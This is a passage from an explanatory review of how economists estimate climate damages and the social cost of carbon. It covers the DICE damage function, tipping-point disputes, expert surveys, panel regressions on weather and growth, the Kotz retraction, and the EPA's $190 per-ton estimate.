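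Barrage and Nordhaus set all three parts at 3 °C and scale them to other temperatures with the square of warming. At 6 °C, each part is four times as large: 6.5% from the pooled estimates, 4% from tipping points and 2% from judgement. Their warning that they calibrated the curve for 1 to 4 °C applies to each part. They add that the quadratic does not capture any thresholds at 1.5 or 2 °C beyond those in the tipping-point study.

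### The dispute over tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The 1% in DICE-2023 comes from a 2021 article by the economist Simon Dietz and three colleagues, who combined simplified models of eight tipping points in one integrated assessment model. They included thawing permafrost, the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, dieback of the Amazon forest and a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation. Together, the eight tipping points lowered world consumption by about 1% at 3 °C of warming and 1.4% at 6 °C.

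Steve Keen and five co-authors, including the tipping-point researcher Timothy Lenton, challenged the article in 2022. They argued that such small losses could not be reconciled with the scientific literature. A world 6 °C warmer that had passed these thresholds would have profoundly different coasts, forests and rainfall, and they did not find it credible that these changes would reduce consumption by only 1.4%. Dietz and his colleagues replied that the modelling was informative even if the estimates were probably a lower bound.

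Much of the disagreement is about how to convert a physical change into an economic loss. In the Dietz model, thawing permafrost releases greenhouse gases, which cause more warming, and a damage function for ordinary warming then converts the extra warming into lost output. If that function is too mild, the estimated loss can be far too small even when the physics is sound. Keen and his co-authors gave good reasons to expect a larger loss, but they did not show whether it should be 3% or 30%.

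If the 1% is probably a lower bound, as the reply suggests, DICE-2023's total of 3.12% adds a low estimate to two central ones, and a central total should be higher. At 6 °C, DICE-2023 may instead overstate this component relative to the original study, because its quadratic damage function raises the 1% to 4%, nearly three times what Dietz and his colleagues found.

### How many independent estimates there are

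Three research groups produced nine of the 13 studies behind the DICE-2013R curve. Five came from Nordhaus, and the other two main modellers produced four between them. Ten of the 49 estimates in the larger 2017 collection were also Nordhaus's.

Removing duplicates does not make the remaining estimates independent. Howard and Sterner found that estimates from the same type of model still resembled one another more than chance would explain. Studies can also share inputs without citing each other's totals. Computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how a loss in one market spreads to others, often start from the same sector studies as the older accounts. Even recent accounts rested on data from the 1990s.

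There is a standard formula for how much this matters. If n estimates are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Nobody has measured ρ for climate damages, but even modest values have a large effect. With a correlation of 0.3, the 20 studies that Howard and Sterner kept in 2017 are worth three independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about seven.

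Nine years later, Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, used a larger pool of 105 estimates from 38 studies. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between studies, going from 20 studies to 38 raises the equivalent number of independent studies only from 3.0 to 3.1. Adding more studies can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 3.3.

The larger pool still changed the curve considerably. The best-fitting exponent was 1.5 instead of 2, and the loss at 3 °C, excluding catastrophe, fell to 3.2%. Including catastrophe raised the loss to 12.5%, but the standard error on the catastrophe term was larger than the term. Including effects on economic growth but not catastrophe gave 9.2%, which fell to 6.3% when Howard and Sterner replaced a single contested study of weather and growth with another.

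## Using expert surveys in place of the modeller's judgement, 2015 to 2026

However many studies a modeller pools, someone still has to decide how much to add for the harms the studies omit. Economists can instead survey specialists about the total loss, including those harms. Since 2015 they have used such surveys in two ways. Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan, of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, put the answers into DICE. Pindyck, who thought governments should not take a carbon price from models like DICE, used survey answers to calculate a price without one.

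### Putting the answers into DICE

Howard and Sylvan (2015), in *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change*, surveyed people who had published on climate change in leading economics or environmental economics journals since 1994. They invited 1,103 people, and 365 completed the questionnaire. One question asked for a best guess of how 3 °C of warming by about 2090 would affect world output, including effects without a market price and allowing for adaptation. Its wording closely followed that of the 1994 survey.

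The 234 people who answered the question gave a mean expected loss of 10.2% and a median of 5.5%. (Howard and Sylvan restate these as 9.2% and 5% in a later report.) Even the median is more than twice the 2.4% in DICE-2013R. Individual answers ranged from a loss of 60% to a gain of 29%. The mean expected loss was 7.1% among authors from economics journals and 11.5% among those from environmental economics journals.

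Howard and Sylvan also asked how likely it was that 3 °C of warming would permanently cost the world at least 25% of its income. The mean answer was 22% and the median 10%. They give the mean answer from 1994 as 4.8%, so the 0.6% that Nordhaus and Boyer used probably did leave out the most pessimistic respondents.

To recalibrate the model, Howard and Sylvan (2016), in *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd*, kept DICE's quadratic and divided the mean loss by 3², which gives

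loss (%) = 1.13 × T²

They had also asked which constant discount rate to use for the social cost of carbon. The mean answer was about 3% and the median 2%, while the rate in DICE-2013R averages about 4.25% over the model's first century. The table shows the two changes separately for a ton emitted in 2015.

| Discounting | Cost per ton with DICE damages | Cost per ton with survey damages |
|---|---|---|
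| As in DICE-2013R | $23 | $113 |
| 3% | $51 | $222 |
| 2% | $122 | $499 |

Using the survey damages multiplies the cost by four to five at every discount rate. Moving to a 3% rate roughly doubles it, and moving to 2% multiplies it by four to five. So neither change alone would produce the roughly tenfold rise that Howard and Sylvan report, from $23 to $222, but the damages contribute more than the discounting.

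The mean loss is nearly twice the median. With DICE's own discounting, the median loss would raise the cost only to about $56, based on interpolation between the costs that Howard and Sylvan report for other groups. But the median respondent also wanted a lower discount rate. Using the median for both questions gives about $260, slightly more than using the mean for both, so the result is less fragile than the gap between the mean and median losses suggests.

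The damage question covered a single temperature, so the loss at every other temperature still came from DICE's squared term. Howard and Sylvan tested one alternative. The median respondent thought that climate change would begin to harm the world economy by 2025, and they translated this into a loss of zero at 1 °C. The curve through both points is

loss (%) = 1.70 × (T² − T)

The curve lies below the plain quadratic up to 3 °C and above it at higher temperatures, reaching 51% instead of 41% at 6 °C, a level of warming no respondent had addressed. The cost per ton rose from $113 to $144. Assuming less harm at low warming therefore strengthened the case for cutting emissions, but only because a single formula had to fit both points.

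The experts' answers about catastrophe were difficult to model in DICE. Howard and Sylvan fitted several probability distributions to the loss at 3 °C and ran DICE with 1,000 draws from each. A thin-tailed distribution raised the average cost from $113 to $197. With fat-tailed distributions, some draws destroyed so much output that DICE gave unrealistic results or no solution. Howard and Sylvan left those distributions out for this practical reason, not because they had evidence that such losses were impossible.

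For *Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (2021), Howard and Sylvan invited 2,169 economists, now including authors from development journals, and 738 took part. Respondents expected a loss of about 5% of output at 3 °C, close to the median of the earlier survey. Yet 74% now wanted "immediate and drastic action", up from 50%. Asked what had most changed their views over five years, 52% chose extreme weather and only about 30% chose new findings in economics.

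This time Howard and Sylvan also asked about higher temperatures. The respondents put the annual loss at more than $140 trillion at 5 °C and $730 trillion at 7 °C. Dollar losses depend on the size of the economy as well as on warming, so these two figures alone do not determine the shape of a damage function.

### A carbon price without a climate model

Pindyck put his own proposal into practice. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018), a draft of his 2019 article, describes his survey of scientists and economists whose work on climate change was among the most cited of the previous ten years. He wrote to 6,833 of them in 2016. About 1,000 replied, and about 600 gave usable answers.

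He did not mention temperature in his questions. He asked for:

- the growth rate of emissions over the next 50 years without new policies
- the most likely loss of world output in 2066 and in 2150
- the chance that the loss in 2066 would be at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%
- the growth rate of emissions that would almost rule out a loss of 20% or more
- the right discount rate
- their confidence in each answer on most of these questions, from 1 to 5

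Pindyck then fitted a probability distribution to the five chances, which gives the expected loss in 2066. Cutting off the distribution at 20% gives a smaller expected loss, and the difference between the two is the gain from ruling out catastrophe. The present value of that gain is

B = β × Y × (L₀ − L₁) / [(R − g) × (R + β − g) × (1 − e^(−50β))]

L₀ is the expected loss in 2066 without new policies, and L₁ is the expected loss after the cut-off. Y is world output today and g is its growth rate, which Pindyck set at 2%. R is the discount rate. β sets how quickly losses approach their maximum, and he derived it from the most likely losses in 2066 and 2150.

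The emission cuts needed to rule out catastrophe are

ΔE = (m₀ − m₁) × E / [(R − m₀) × (R − m₁)]

where E is emissions today, m₀ is their growth rate without new policies and m₁ is the growth rate that avoids a catastrophe. Pindyck discounts future tons as well as future dollars, because he assumes that the cost of cutting a ton stays constant. B divided by ΔE, the average price from his 2015 outline, is then the highest constant cost per ton at which the whole programme of cuts would pay for itself.

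His worked example starts with a 5% chance of losing 20% of output, a 4% chance of losing 50% and a 91% chance of a smaller loss or none. The expected loss is 5.1%, and ruling out the two large losses lowers it to 2.3%. With output of $75 trillion, emissions of 33 billion tons, a β of 0.01 and a discount rate of 4%, B is $89 trillion. If emissions fall by 2% a year instead of growing by 2% a year, ΔE is 1.1 trillion tons, so the price is $81 per ton.

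Pindyck counts only the benefit of ruling out losses of 20% or more, but cuts on this scale would presumably also make losses of 5 or 10% less likely. Leaving out that benefit makes the price too low if the experts' probabilities are right.

### Discipline and region

Pindyck first calculated a price for each respondent, using a discount rate of 3% and emissions growth of 2.3% for everyone.

| Group | People | Most likely loss in 2066, mean | Price per ton, mean |
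|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 113 | 8.6% | $174 |
| Climate scientists | 220 | 12.1% | $316 |
| North America | 170 | 11.5% | $285 |
| Europe | 158 | 11.5% | $284 |
| Developing countries | 30 | 11.7% | $374 |
| Everyone | 386 | 10.8% | $291 |

As in the 1994 survey, climate scientists expected larger losses than economists, but this survey included enough climate scientists to make the comparison meaningful. Members of each group also disagreed a great deal with one another. About a third of all respondents had prices below $100, and a few had prices above $1,000. Since the discount rate was the same for everyone, the spread came mostly from different views about the chance of large losses.

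He then fitted one distribution to all the answers in each group and used the group's average discount rate and emissions growth. This changed how the groups compared. Europe and North America had been level, but Europe's price was now $341 to $482 and North America's $207 to $278, depending on the distribution. The economists' price was lower than the climate scientists' with one distribution and higher with another.

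Pindyck's formula accounts for the new gap between the regions. Europeans gave slightly lower averages for both the discount rate and emissions growth. Using the full sample's averages for these two inputs in both regions brings their lowest prices to about $205 and $196. The apparent disagreement between Europe and North America was therefore almost entirely about those inputs, not about damage from climate change.

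### Why the confident experts gave a lower price

Pindyck gets his headline range of $80 to $100 by dropping outliers and keeping only respondents who rated their confidence in the loss probabilities at 3 or more out of 5. He attributes the lower price mainly to confident experts seeing less chance of extreme losses, but his published averages support a different explanation.

Each range in the table below covers the three distributions he fitted. The last column shows the price recalculated with his formula, using the full sample's average discount rate and emissions growth for every group.

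| Respondents | Discount rate | Emissions growth | Pindyck's price | Price with the same two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample (534) | 2.93% | 2.34% | $209–295 | $209–295 |
| Confident (230) | 2.61% | 2.46% | $108–138 | about $230–290 |
| Full sample, more outliers dropped (409) | 2.91% | 2.38% | $147–243 | about $160–260 |
| Confident, more outliers dropped (212) | 2.58% | 2.48% | $67–86 | about $210–270 |

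Keeping only confident experts halves Pindyck's carbon price, but the effect disappears when the two averages are the same for everyone. The printed averages are rounded, so the last row could be wrong by about 10%, which is far too little to restore the gap. Dropping outliers alone lowers the price by roughly 10 to 25%.

The reason is the term R − m₀, the discount rate minus the growth rate of emissions without new policies. Pindyck's formula assumes that these emissions grow forever. As the discount rate falls towards their growth rate, the discounted total of tons to cut grows without limit, and the price per ton falls towards zero. In the sample of confident experts with more outliers dropped, the two rates are only a tenth of a percentage point apart.

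Pindyck counts low sensitivity to the discount rate among the method's advantages. In his worked example, the price falls only from $121 to $65 as the rate rises from 2.5% to 6%. But he sets the growth rates of output and emissions both to 2% in that example, so the terms R − g and R − m₀ cancel out. In the survey the two terms differ, and small changes in either can double or halve the price.

This weakens the case for treating $80 to $100 as the view of the best-informed experts. It also weakens Pindyck's claim to transparency, because the lower range depended most on an assumption in the few equations he kept.

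### Asking the modellers what they leave out

In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp et al., 2024), Frances Moore and her co-authors used a survey to correct the published literature. They collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The mean was $132 a ton for emissions in 2020, and the median was $39.

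They then wrote to 176 of those studies' authors, and 48 gave complete answers. On average, respondents put the mean published estimate at $60 and the true figure at $142. They attributed $16 of the difference to damage functions and $13 to the difficulty of replacing things like ecosystems with goods people can buy. They attributed most of the rest to lower discount rates, tipping points, lasting damage to growth and the unequal effects on rich and poor. They subtracted a few dollars for adaptation and technical progress.

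These answers are weaker evidence against the published estimates than they seem. The authors thought the published mean was $82 too low, but they had also underestimated that mean by $72, so their own best estimate is only $10 above the actual published mean. If they had known that mean, they might have given a higher best estimate or a smaller correction.

For their main result, Moore and colleagues set aside the $142 and used experts' answers on whether each of nine additions to a basic model, such as tipping points, improves the estimate. They converted the degree of agreement into a probability of including each addition, and took discount rates from an earlier survey. They then used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to predict the cost for about 1,800 combinations of these choices. In effect, the method gives more weight to published estimates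 from the kinds of model that experts prefer.

The resulting distribution has a mean of $283, a median of $185 and a 5 to 95% range of $32 to $874. The mean is twice the respondents' own best estimate. Either the respondents had not thought through how much their preferred models would raise the cost, or the reweighting exaggerates the effect. The method of combination also matters, since an alternative based on regression gives a mean of $633.

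The respondents also had a stake in the answer. Most papers in the collection add one or two features to a simpler model and report the new cost, so when their authors say that such features improve the estimates, many are endorsing their own work. They may still be right about tipping points or ecosystems, but economists who had decided against adding those features would have been a useful check.

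### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

None of these surveys tested whether the respondents were good at estimating. Structured expert judgement, a method Roger Cooke developed for risk analysis, tests this before combining the answers.

1. The analyst writes "seed questions" from the experts' field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not.
2. Each expert gives a range for every answer, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.
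3. The analyst checks calibration, which here means how often the truth falls where the expert's percentiles imply that it should.
4. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges score higher, because a very wide range is safe but says little.
5. The scores become weights for combining the experts' answers to the real question.

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten seed questions. About nine of the ranges should contain the truth. If only four do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would do that badly about once in 7,000 tries. That expert would get almost no weight, however many papers they had published. Pindyck's filter, by contrast, kept the people who said they were confident.

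Howard and Sylvan considered seed questions in 2015 but had difficulty finding good ones for climate damages, so they checked answers for contradictions instead. Someone whose best guess is a 30% loss cannot also believe that a loss above 25% has only a 10% chance. About 27% of those who answered the catastrophe question failed this test, and Howard and Sylvan excluded them from some calculations. Consistent answers can still be badly wrong. Howard and Sylvan recommended that future surveys use seed questions.

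The 2021 survey contained something close to a calibration question. Howard and Sylvan asked how much world output had changed in 2020, before the official figure was available. They used the answers only to give a sense of scale, not to weight the respondents. Estimating last year's recession takes some skill with economic statistics, but that skill may have little to do with judging a world 3 °C warmer.

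### How far to trust the answers

Howard and Sylvan defend averaging by arguing that a group's average is usually more accurate than most of its members, citing forecasts of peak rainfall runoff and of the US economy. But errors cancel only if they are at least partly independent, and climate economists read the same papers. Under the earlier formula for correlated studies, with a correlation of 0.3 between respondents, 234 answers carry as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and the 18 answers from 1994 already carried as much as 2.9. The published 95% interval of 8.9 to 11.5% therefore measures uncertainty about the profession's average opinion rather than about the loss itself.

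Self-selection is a serious worry in all four surveys. Only 21% of the people Howard and Sylvan invited in 2015 answered the damage question, and Pindyck got usable answers from about 9%. People who expect disaster may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire, and Pindyck feared that some might exaggerate to influence policy. In 2021 Howard and Sylvan adjusted for different response rates and compared early answers with late ones. They found little difference, though late respondents are only a rough substitute for people who never reply.

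Self-selection could easily account for half of the 10.2% mean loss in the 2015 survey, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap between the survey and DICE-2013R. If those who gave no figure expected a loss of 3% on average, the mean for all 1,103 experts would fall to 4.5%. The average among those who gave no figure would have to be just 0.3% for the overall mean to match the 2.4% in DICE-2013R.

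Respondents can also anchor on numbers they have just read or know well. Pindyck told his respondents that emissions growth might fall to about 2% a year without new policies, and their average answer was 2.3%. He reports that they largely agreed on this question, but the figure in the questionnaire may have produced some of that agreement. In 2021 Howard and Sylvan tried to reduce anchoring by asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles before the middle estimate.

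Anchoring on published models is harder to prevent, because experts are expected to know them. It probably did not inflate the estimates in 2015, since the main models then gave losses of about 2% or less at 3 °C and the median respondent said 5.5%. If respondents started from a published figure and adjusted it too little, as people usually do when anchored, their unanchored estimates would have been even higher. Pindyck describes a different error that raises estimates. A probability cannot be below zero, so someone unsure about a 2% risk can overstate it by far more than they can understate it. Averaging many such answers makes rare catastrophes look more likely than the respondents would judge them to be on reflection.

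The hardest objection to answer is that experts have no track record at 3 °C or more of warming, and structured expert judgement only partly answers it. Seed questions, which test experts against known answers, could cover deaths in a recent heat wave or crop losses in a drought. They would identify experts who are overconfident about such events, but could not show who is right about a world where all of them happen together and permanently, because nobody has ever received feedback on a forecast of that kind. Howard and Sylvan acknowledge that the National Academies committee favoured elicitation for future population, output and emissions but cautioned against it for climate damages.

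## Regressions on observed weather, 2012 to 2026

Metcalf and Stock had placed their hopes in the work of economists who measured the effects of hot weather. These economists had decades of temperature and income records, so they needed neither expert opinion nor older damage estimates. Their results were soon in use. The EDHEC Climate Institute notes that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics takes its damage function from one such study and that central banks took theirs from another. But the losses that economists estimate from these records for the end of the century range from about 1% of world output to more than half.

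### Comparing a country with itself

Unlike the older cross-section method, a panel regression follows many countries over many years and compares each country with itself. In simplified form, the equation is

growth of output per person = effect of temperature and rain + country effect + year effect + trend + error

The country effect absorbs whatever stays the same in a country, such as its geography. The year effect absorbs whatever affects all countries at once, such as a jump in the price of oil. Some researchers also give each country its own trend.

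Suppose a country's economy normally grows by 4% a year, and a worldwide slump lowers growth everywhere by one percentage point. The country should grow by 3% that year. If it grows by only 2%, and its weather is 1 °C hotter than usual while other countries have normal temperatures, the missing point counts as evidence that heat slows growth. The regression averages over thousands of cases because a single one is weak evidence.

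Weather varies from year to year largely by chance, so a hot year resembles an experiment. But it shows only the response to a short fluctuation. Farmers cannot change crops in the middle of a heat wave, though they could over 20 years, so the response may overstate the harm from lasting warming. It may also understate that harm, since a region can get through one dry year on stored water but not through 20.

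*Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (Dell, Jones and Olken, 2012) applied the method to half a century of data. It assumed a straight-line relationship but allowed it to differ between rich and poor countries. A country counted as poor if its income was below the median when it entered the data. In poor countries, a year that was 1 °C hotter lowered growth by 1.4 percentage points, according to *The GDP-Temperature relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021). Rich countries showed no clear effect. Dell, Jones and Olken also found that heat reduced industrial output and political stability.

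In 2015, Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel used data from 166 countries from 1960 to 2010 to model economic growth as a function of temperature and its square. Growth peaked at an annual average temperature of 13 °C, so a warmer year helped cool countries and hurt hot ones, whether rich or poor. They projected that unmitigated warming would lower world income by 23% by 2100. Their scenario reaches about 4.3 °C of warming, for which the DICE-2023 equation gives a loss of about 6%.

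### From a hot year to a loss in 2100

The regression itself contains no information about 2100. To get from the response to past weather to a loss at the end of the century, a researcher has to assume:

1. a path of future warming
2. how population and output would grow without it
3. that a permanent extra degree does the same harm each year as a single hot year, with no further adaptation and no damage that builds up physically
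4. that the fitted curve continues beyond the temperatures in the data
5. that the same curve applies to every country, and to 2090 as well as 1970
6. that warming does no harm through the worldwide changes that the year effects remove
7. that the lost output either comes back when the heat ends or is gone for good

The estimated damage usually depends most on whether output is assumed to recover after the heat ends. A level effect lowers output only while the heat lasts, whereas a growth effect lowers the growth rate, so the losses accumulate. At 2% a year, an economy grows to 4.88 times its original size in 80 years. A 1% level effect reduces this to 4.83 times. If growth is instead 0.1 percentage points lower each year, the economy reaches 4.51 times its original size, about 7.5% less than it would have without the effect.

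The coefficient for poor countries, 1.4% per degree, implies very different losses depending on whether warming affects the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose a country warms steadily by 3 °C over 80 years. If the coefficient is a level effect, output at the end is about 4% lower than it would have been without the warming. If it is a growth effect, annual growth is 2.1 percentage points lower on average, and output ends up about 80% lower.

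In principle, growth in the years after a hot one should show whether heat has a level effect or a growth effect. Output rebounds only under a level effect, catching up once the weather returns to normal, so growth is below average in the hot year and above average in the next. Newell and colleagues found signs of a rebound in the results of both Dell's and Burke's teams. When Burke and his co-authors included the effects of earlier years, the total effect on growth was never statistically distinguishable from zero.

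Both teams had reasons to expect lasting harm. Dell and her co-authors suggested that heat could reduce investment in institutions, which would slow later productivity growth. Burke and his co-authors argued that people save less in a bad year and that heat impairs the thinking that new technology depends on. These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence that they affect whole national economies. Dell and her co-authors wrote only that heat "may" reduce growth rates.

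*Climate determinism reborn* (2025) raises the more basic objection that these regressions use the level of temperature to explain the rate of economic growth. If a permanently warmer climate lowered growth forever, the income gap between two countries that differed only in temperature would widen without limit. Recasting the same regressions in a standard growth framework gives much smaller effects.

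The truth may lie between the two extremes. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) describes a method developed by Ishan Nath and co-authors that measures how long both the heat and the loss last. They divide the total output lost over the years after a hot spell by the total extra warmth over the same years. Suppose a hot spell raises temperature by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 °C in three successive years, and output is lower by 1, 1 and 0.75%. The warmth adds up to 1.75 °C and the lost output to 2.75%, so the loss is about 1.6% per degree. Without the division, a researcher could mistake the effects of lingering heat for lasting damage from the initial heat.

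### Eight hundred specifications

Economic theory does not determine which form the equation should take, so Newell and colleagues tested 800 versions on Burke's data. They combined five treatments of temperature, ranging from leaving it out to fitting a flexible curve, with five treatments of rainfall, four assumptions about persistence and eight sets of controls for time and region. They fitted each version to part of the record, used it to predict the rest, and kept those that predicted about as well as the best.

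| Versions that predicted best | 95% range for the effect on world output in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Growth effects | −84% to +359% |
| Level effects | −8.5% to +1.8% |

The version that Burke and his co-authors preferred, which projects a 23% loss, was not among the best in any of the tests. Removing the controls for country trends from Burke's equation, or adding them to Dell's, is enough to change the sign of the projected effect on output in 2100.

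Regressions that left out temperature predicted growth as well as the best ones that included it. Temperature could still have a substantial effect, because so many other things change a country's growth from year to year that including temperature would hardly improve a forecast. For the same reason, forecast tests are a weak way to choose between damage functions that imply very different losses in 2100.

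Most of the best-performing versions used level effects, and together with the rebound after hot years this is fair evidence against large growth effects. The narrow range in the table is less informative than it looks, because a level effect cannot accumulate, so it cannot produce a very large loss from ordinary weather data. Newell and his co-authors also note that their central losses of 1 to 3% agree with the main integrated assessment models. But those models include harms that output does not measure, such as those to health and ecosystems, so a similar total does not confirm them.

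Other data support growth effects. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) used records for regions within countries and found that annual temperature affected growth but not the level of output. Its annual regression implies that 2 °C of warming would lower average income in 2100 by about 35%. A second regression on the same data compared changes over decades, which is closer to climate change and gives people time to adapt. This regression found no statistically significant change in world income, although the hottest regions still suffered large losses. The insignificant result doesn't prove that the loss is zero, but the projected loss depends heavily on which regression is used.

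Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that more work on the historical record cannot solve the problem. The effect of heat differs between countries and changes as they get richer and install air conditioning. Fitting a separate curve for each country and period would therefore be more realistic, but dividing Burke's 6,584 observations among 166 countries and five decades would leave about eight for each curve. Researchers have to assume that some of these differences do not exist, and economic disasters and booms that happen to fall in hot or cold years can then strongly affect the result.

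As Jabusch pointed out, the paper is not evidence that warming does little economic harm, though some readers took it that way. If the record cannot identify how warming affects the economy, it cannot show that the effect is weak. Curtin and Burgess say their analysis does not rule out a cost from carbon emissions.

### Global temperature in place of local temperature

Year effects keep worldwide recessions from distorting the estimates in a panel regression, but they also exclude the harm that a hotter planet does to every country at once. Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, therefore measured the effect of global average temperature directly. They used data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2019 and a series beginning in 1860 for 43 countries.

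1. They removed the long-run trend from global temperature, which left unexpected swings from causes such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions.
2. They traced what happened to world output per person in the ten years after each swing. Scaled up to 1 °C, a swing lowered output by as much as 14% after six years, with a 95% interval of 6 to 22%. In the longer series, the largest fall was 18%.
3. They corrected for the heat that lingers after a swing by dividing the total response of output by the total response of temperature. A permanent rise of 1 °C then lowers output by 22% in the shorter series and 34% in the longer one.
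4. They put the estimate for the shorter series into a growth model in which heat lowers productivity. Warming that reaches 3 °C in 2100, about 2 °C more than in 2024, lowers output per person by 53%, with an interval of 29 to 77%.

In DICE-2023, warming from 1 to 3 °C costs less than 3% of output. Bilal and Känzig estimate a social cost of carbon of more than $1,200 a ton, with an interval of $399 to $2,015. Their estimate does not depend on growth effects, since they assumed that heat lowers only the level of productivity, though for a long time.

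The estimates depend mostly on the choice of temperature series. When they repeated the analysis with each country's own temperature instead of global temperature, a permanent one-degree rise reduced output by 3% and the social cost of carbon was $149. Neither the welfare loss nor the social cost of carbon was statistically significant. They argue that storms, droughts and heavy rain depend more on the oceans and on moisture in the air around the world than on whether one country has a warm year. In their data, global temperature predicts such extremes much better than local temperature does.

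That is a convincing reason to look beyond local temperature, but four kinds of extreme weather explain only about half of the estimated effect, and trade between countries explains too little to account for the rest. The remainder could be harm that Bilal and Känzig did not measure, or something else that tended to hurt the world economy after warm years.

Controlling for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates left the result about the same, as did leaving out El Niño and volcanoes or using shorter periods. Even so, the 173 countries share a single history of global temperature. A severe recession that followed a warm year by chance would appear in most of their records, so adding countries does little to rule out coincidence.

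The estimates also extrapolate well beyond the data. Natural swings usually move the global average temperature by a tenth or two of a degree, and Bilal and Känzig used them to estimate the effect of a one-degree rise and then of a further, permanent two degrees. They acknowledge that this assumes the relationship holds outside the observed range, and point out that studies of local temperature make the same assumption.

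Their estimate implies that world output per person would be more than 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. In the speech *Climate change and monetary policy*, Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, converts this figure into a loss of 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Growth varies by far more than that for other reasons, so the historical record is compatible with both this loss and a much smaller one.

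The headline figure has also roughly doubled since a November 2024 draft, in which Bilal and Känzig reported a loss of 12% per degree. That 12% is close to the published article's 14% for a temporary temperature swing, so part of the increase probably comes from converting a temporary swing into a permanent rise. The EDHEC Climate Institute credits the article with testing whether local studies miss shocks common to all countries, but notes that it provides less of the country-level detail that banks and other users of climate scenarios increasingly need.

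The disagreement affects whether a country should cut emissions on its own. Bilal and Känzig cite an average cost of $80 per ton of emissions cut. If a ton does $149 of harm worldwide, the harm to the United States is less than $80, so the country gains from cutting emissions only if others do the same. Under Bilal and Känzig's own estimate of the harm per ton, the harm to the United States exceeds $80, so the country gains even if it acts alone.

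### A retraction and the central banks' scenarios

On 17 April 2024, *Nature* published a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. They related economic growth in regions within countries to changes in temperature and rainfall, and estimated that climate change would lower average income by 19% within 26 years and cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. With high emissions, they projected a loss of 62% of world output by 2100.

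In November 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and bank supervisors, adopted the study's damage function for its long-term climate scenarios. Banks and supervisors use these scenarios to consider how climate change might affect the financial system. NGFS (2024) reported that the change significantly increased projected losses. According to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, they reached 15% of output by 2050 and 30% by 2100, about three times the earlier figures. The network valued the function because it included rainfall and weather variability and assumed that shocks affect growth for some time but not forever.

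In one of two critiques published in August 2025, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan. Excluding Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss in 2100 from about three times the earlier estimates to roughly the same size. The Times of Central Asia's *Journal Retracts Climate Study After Discovering Errors in Uzbekistan's Economic Data* (2025) reports that the errors were in the figures for 1995 to 1999.

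The other critique, Christof Schötz's *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change* (2025), was about the margin of error. Regions of the same country often boom or slump together, so a hundred of them provide far less evidence than a hundred unrelated economies. Schötz recalculated the uncertainty by treating all regions of a country in a given year as one group. In most of the comparisons he plotted, the losses under high and low emissions were then statistically indistinguishable until at least 2100.

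The study's authors retracted it on 3 December 2025. In the journal's notice, they acknowledge that the necessary changes were "too substantial for a correction" (quoted in Retraction Watch, 2025). The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says that they and the institute take full responsibility and that they will submit a new version for peer review.

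Their revised analysis gives a loss of 17% after 26 years, only slightly below the original 19%, with a wider range of uncertainty. This result reflects both the corrected data and changes the authors made to the method. Dropping Uzbekistan from the data while keeping the original method had cut the estimated loss in 2100 by about two thirds. These two results are for different dates, but they suggest that the effect of the bad data depends heavily on other choices in the model. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that correlations weaken with distance.

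In August 2025 the NGFS had told users that the revision had "limited impacts on results". After the retraction it left the scenarios available and asked users to take the retraction into account. NGFS (2025) lists the affected results, which include every estimate from its main macroeconomic model that covers physical damage, alone or combined with climate policy. Results for climate policy alone did not use the Kotz function. The NGFS promised an updated method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and set up an independent scientific advisory committee.

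Five years of bad data from one country had passed peer review and been used in the scenarios of a network with 147 member institutions. Critics could find the problems because the authors had published their data and code. Nobody could check DICE's half-percent allowance for omitted harms this way, because it isn't based on data.

### The $190 estimate and its withdrawal

The US government's last official carbon price used weather regressions for particular harms rather than total output. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced DICE, PAGE and FUND with three new damage modules. It ran all three with the same climate model and the same projections of population, income and emissions, and it discounted future losses at rates that vary with economic growth.

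- The Data-driven Spatial Climate Impact Model adds up losses from deaths, farming, energy use, labour and rising seas. Researchers estimated much of it from local weather and allowed people's responses to vary with income and climate, which is a way to include adaptation.
- The Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator, which had produced the earlier $185 estimate, covers health, farming, energy and coasts.
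- The remaining module is a global damage function from Howard and Sterner's 2017 pooled study.

The EPA averaged the three with equal weight. With a discount rate that starts at about 2%, the result was $190 for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. A starting rate of 2.5% gave $120 and one of 1.5% gave $340.

At the 2% discount rate, each module gave between about $190 and $200. In 2010, PAGE's estimate had been five times FUND's. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the modules used the same projections, climate model and discounting. Howard and Sterner's function also covers losses in the whole economy, while the other two add up only four or five kinds of harm. If all three were accurate about what they cover, Howard and Sterner's should give a clearly higher total.

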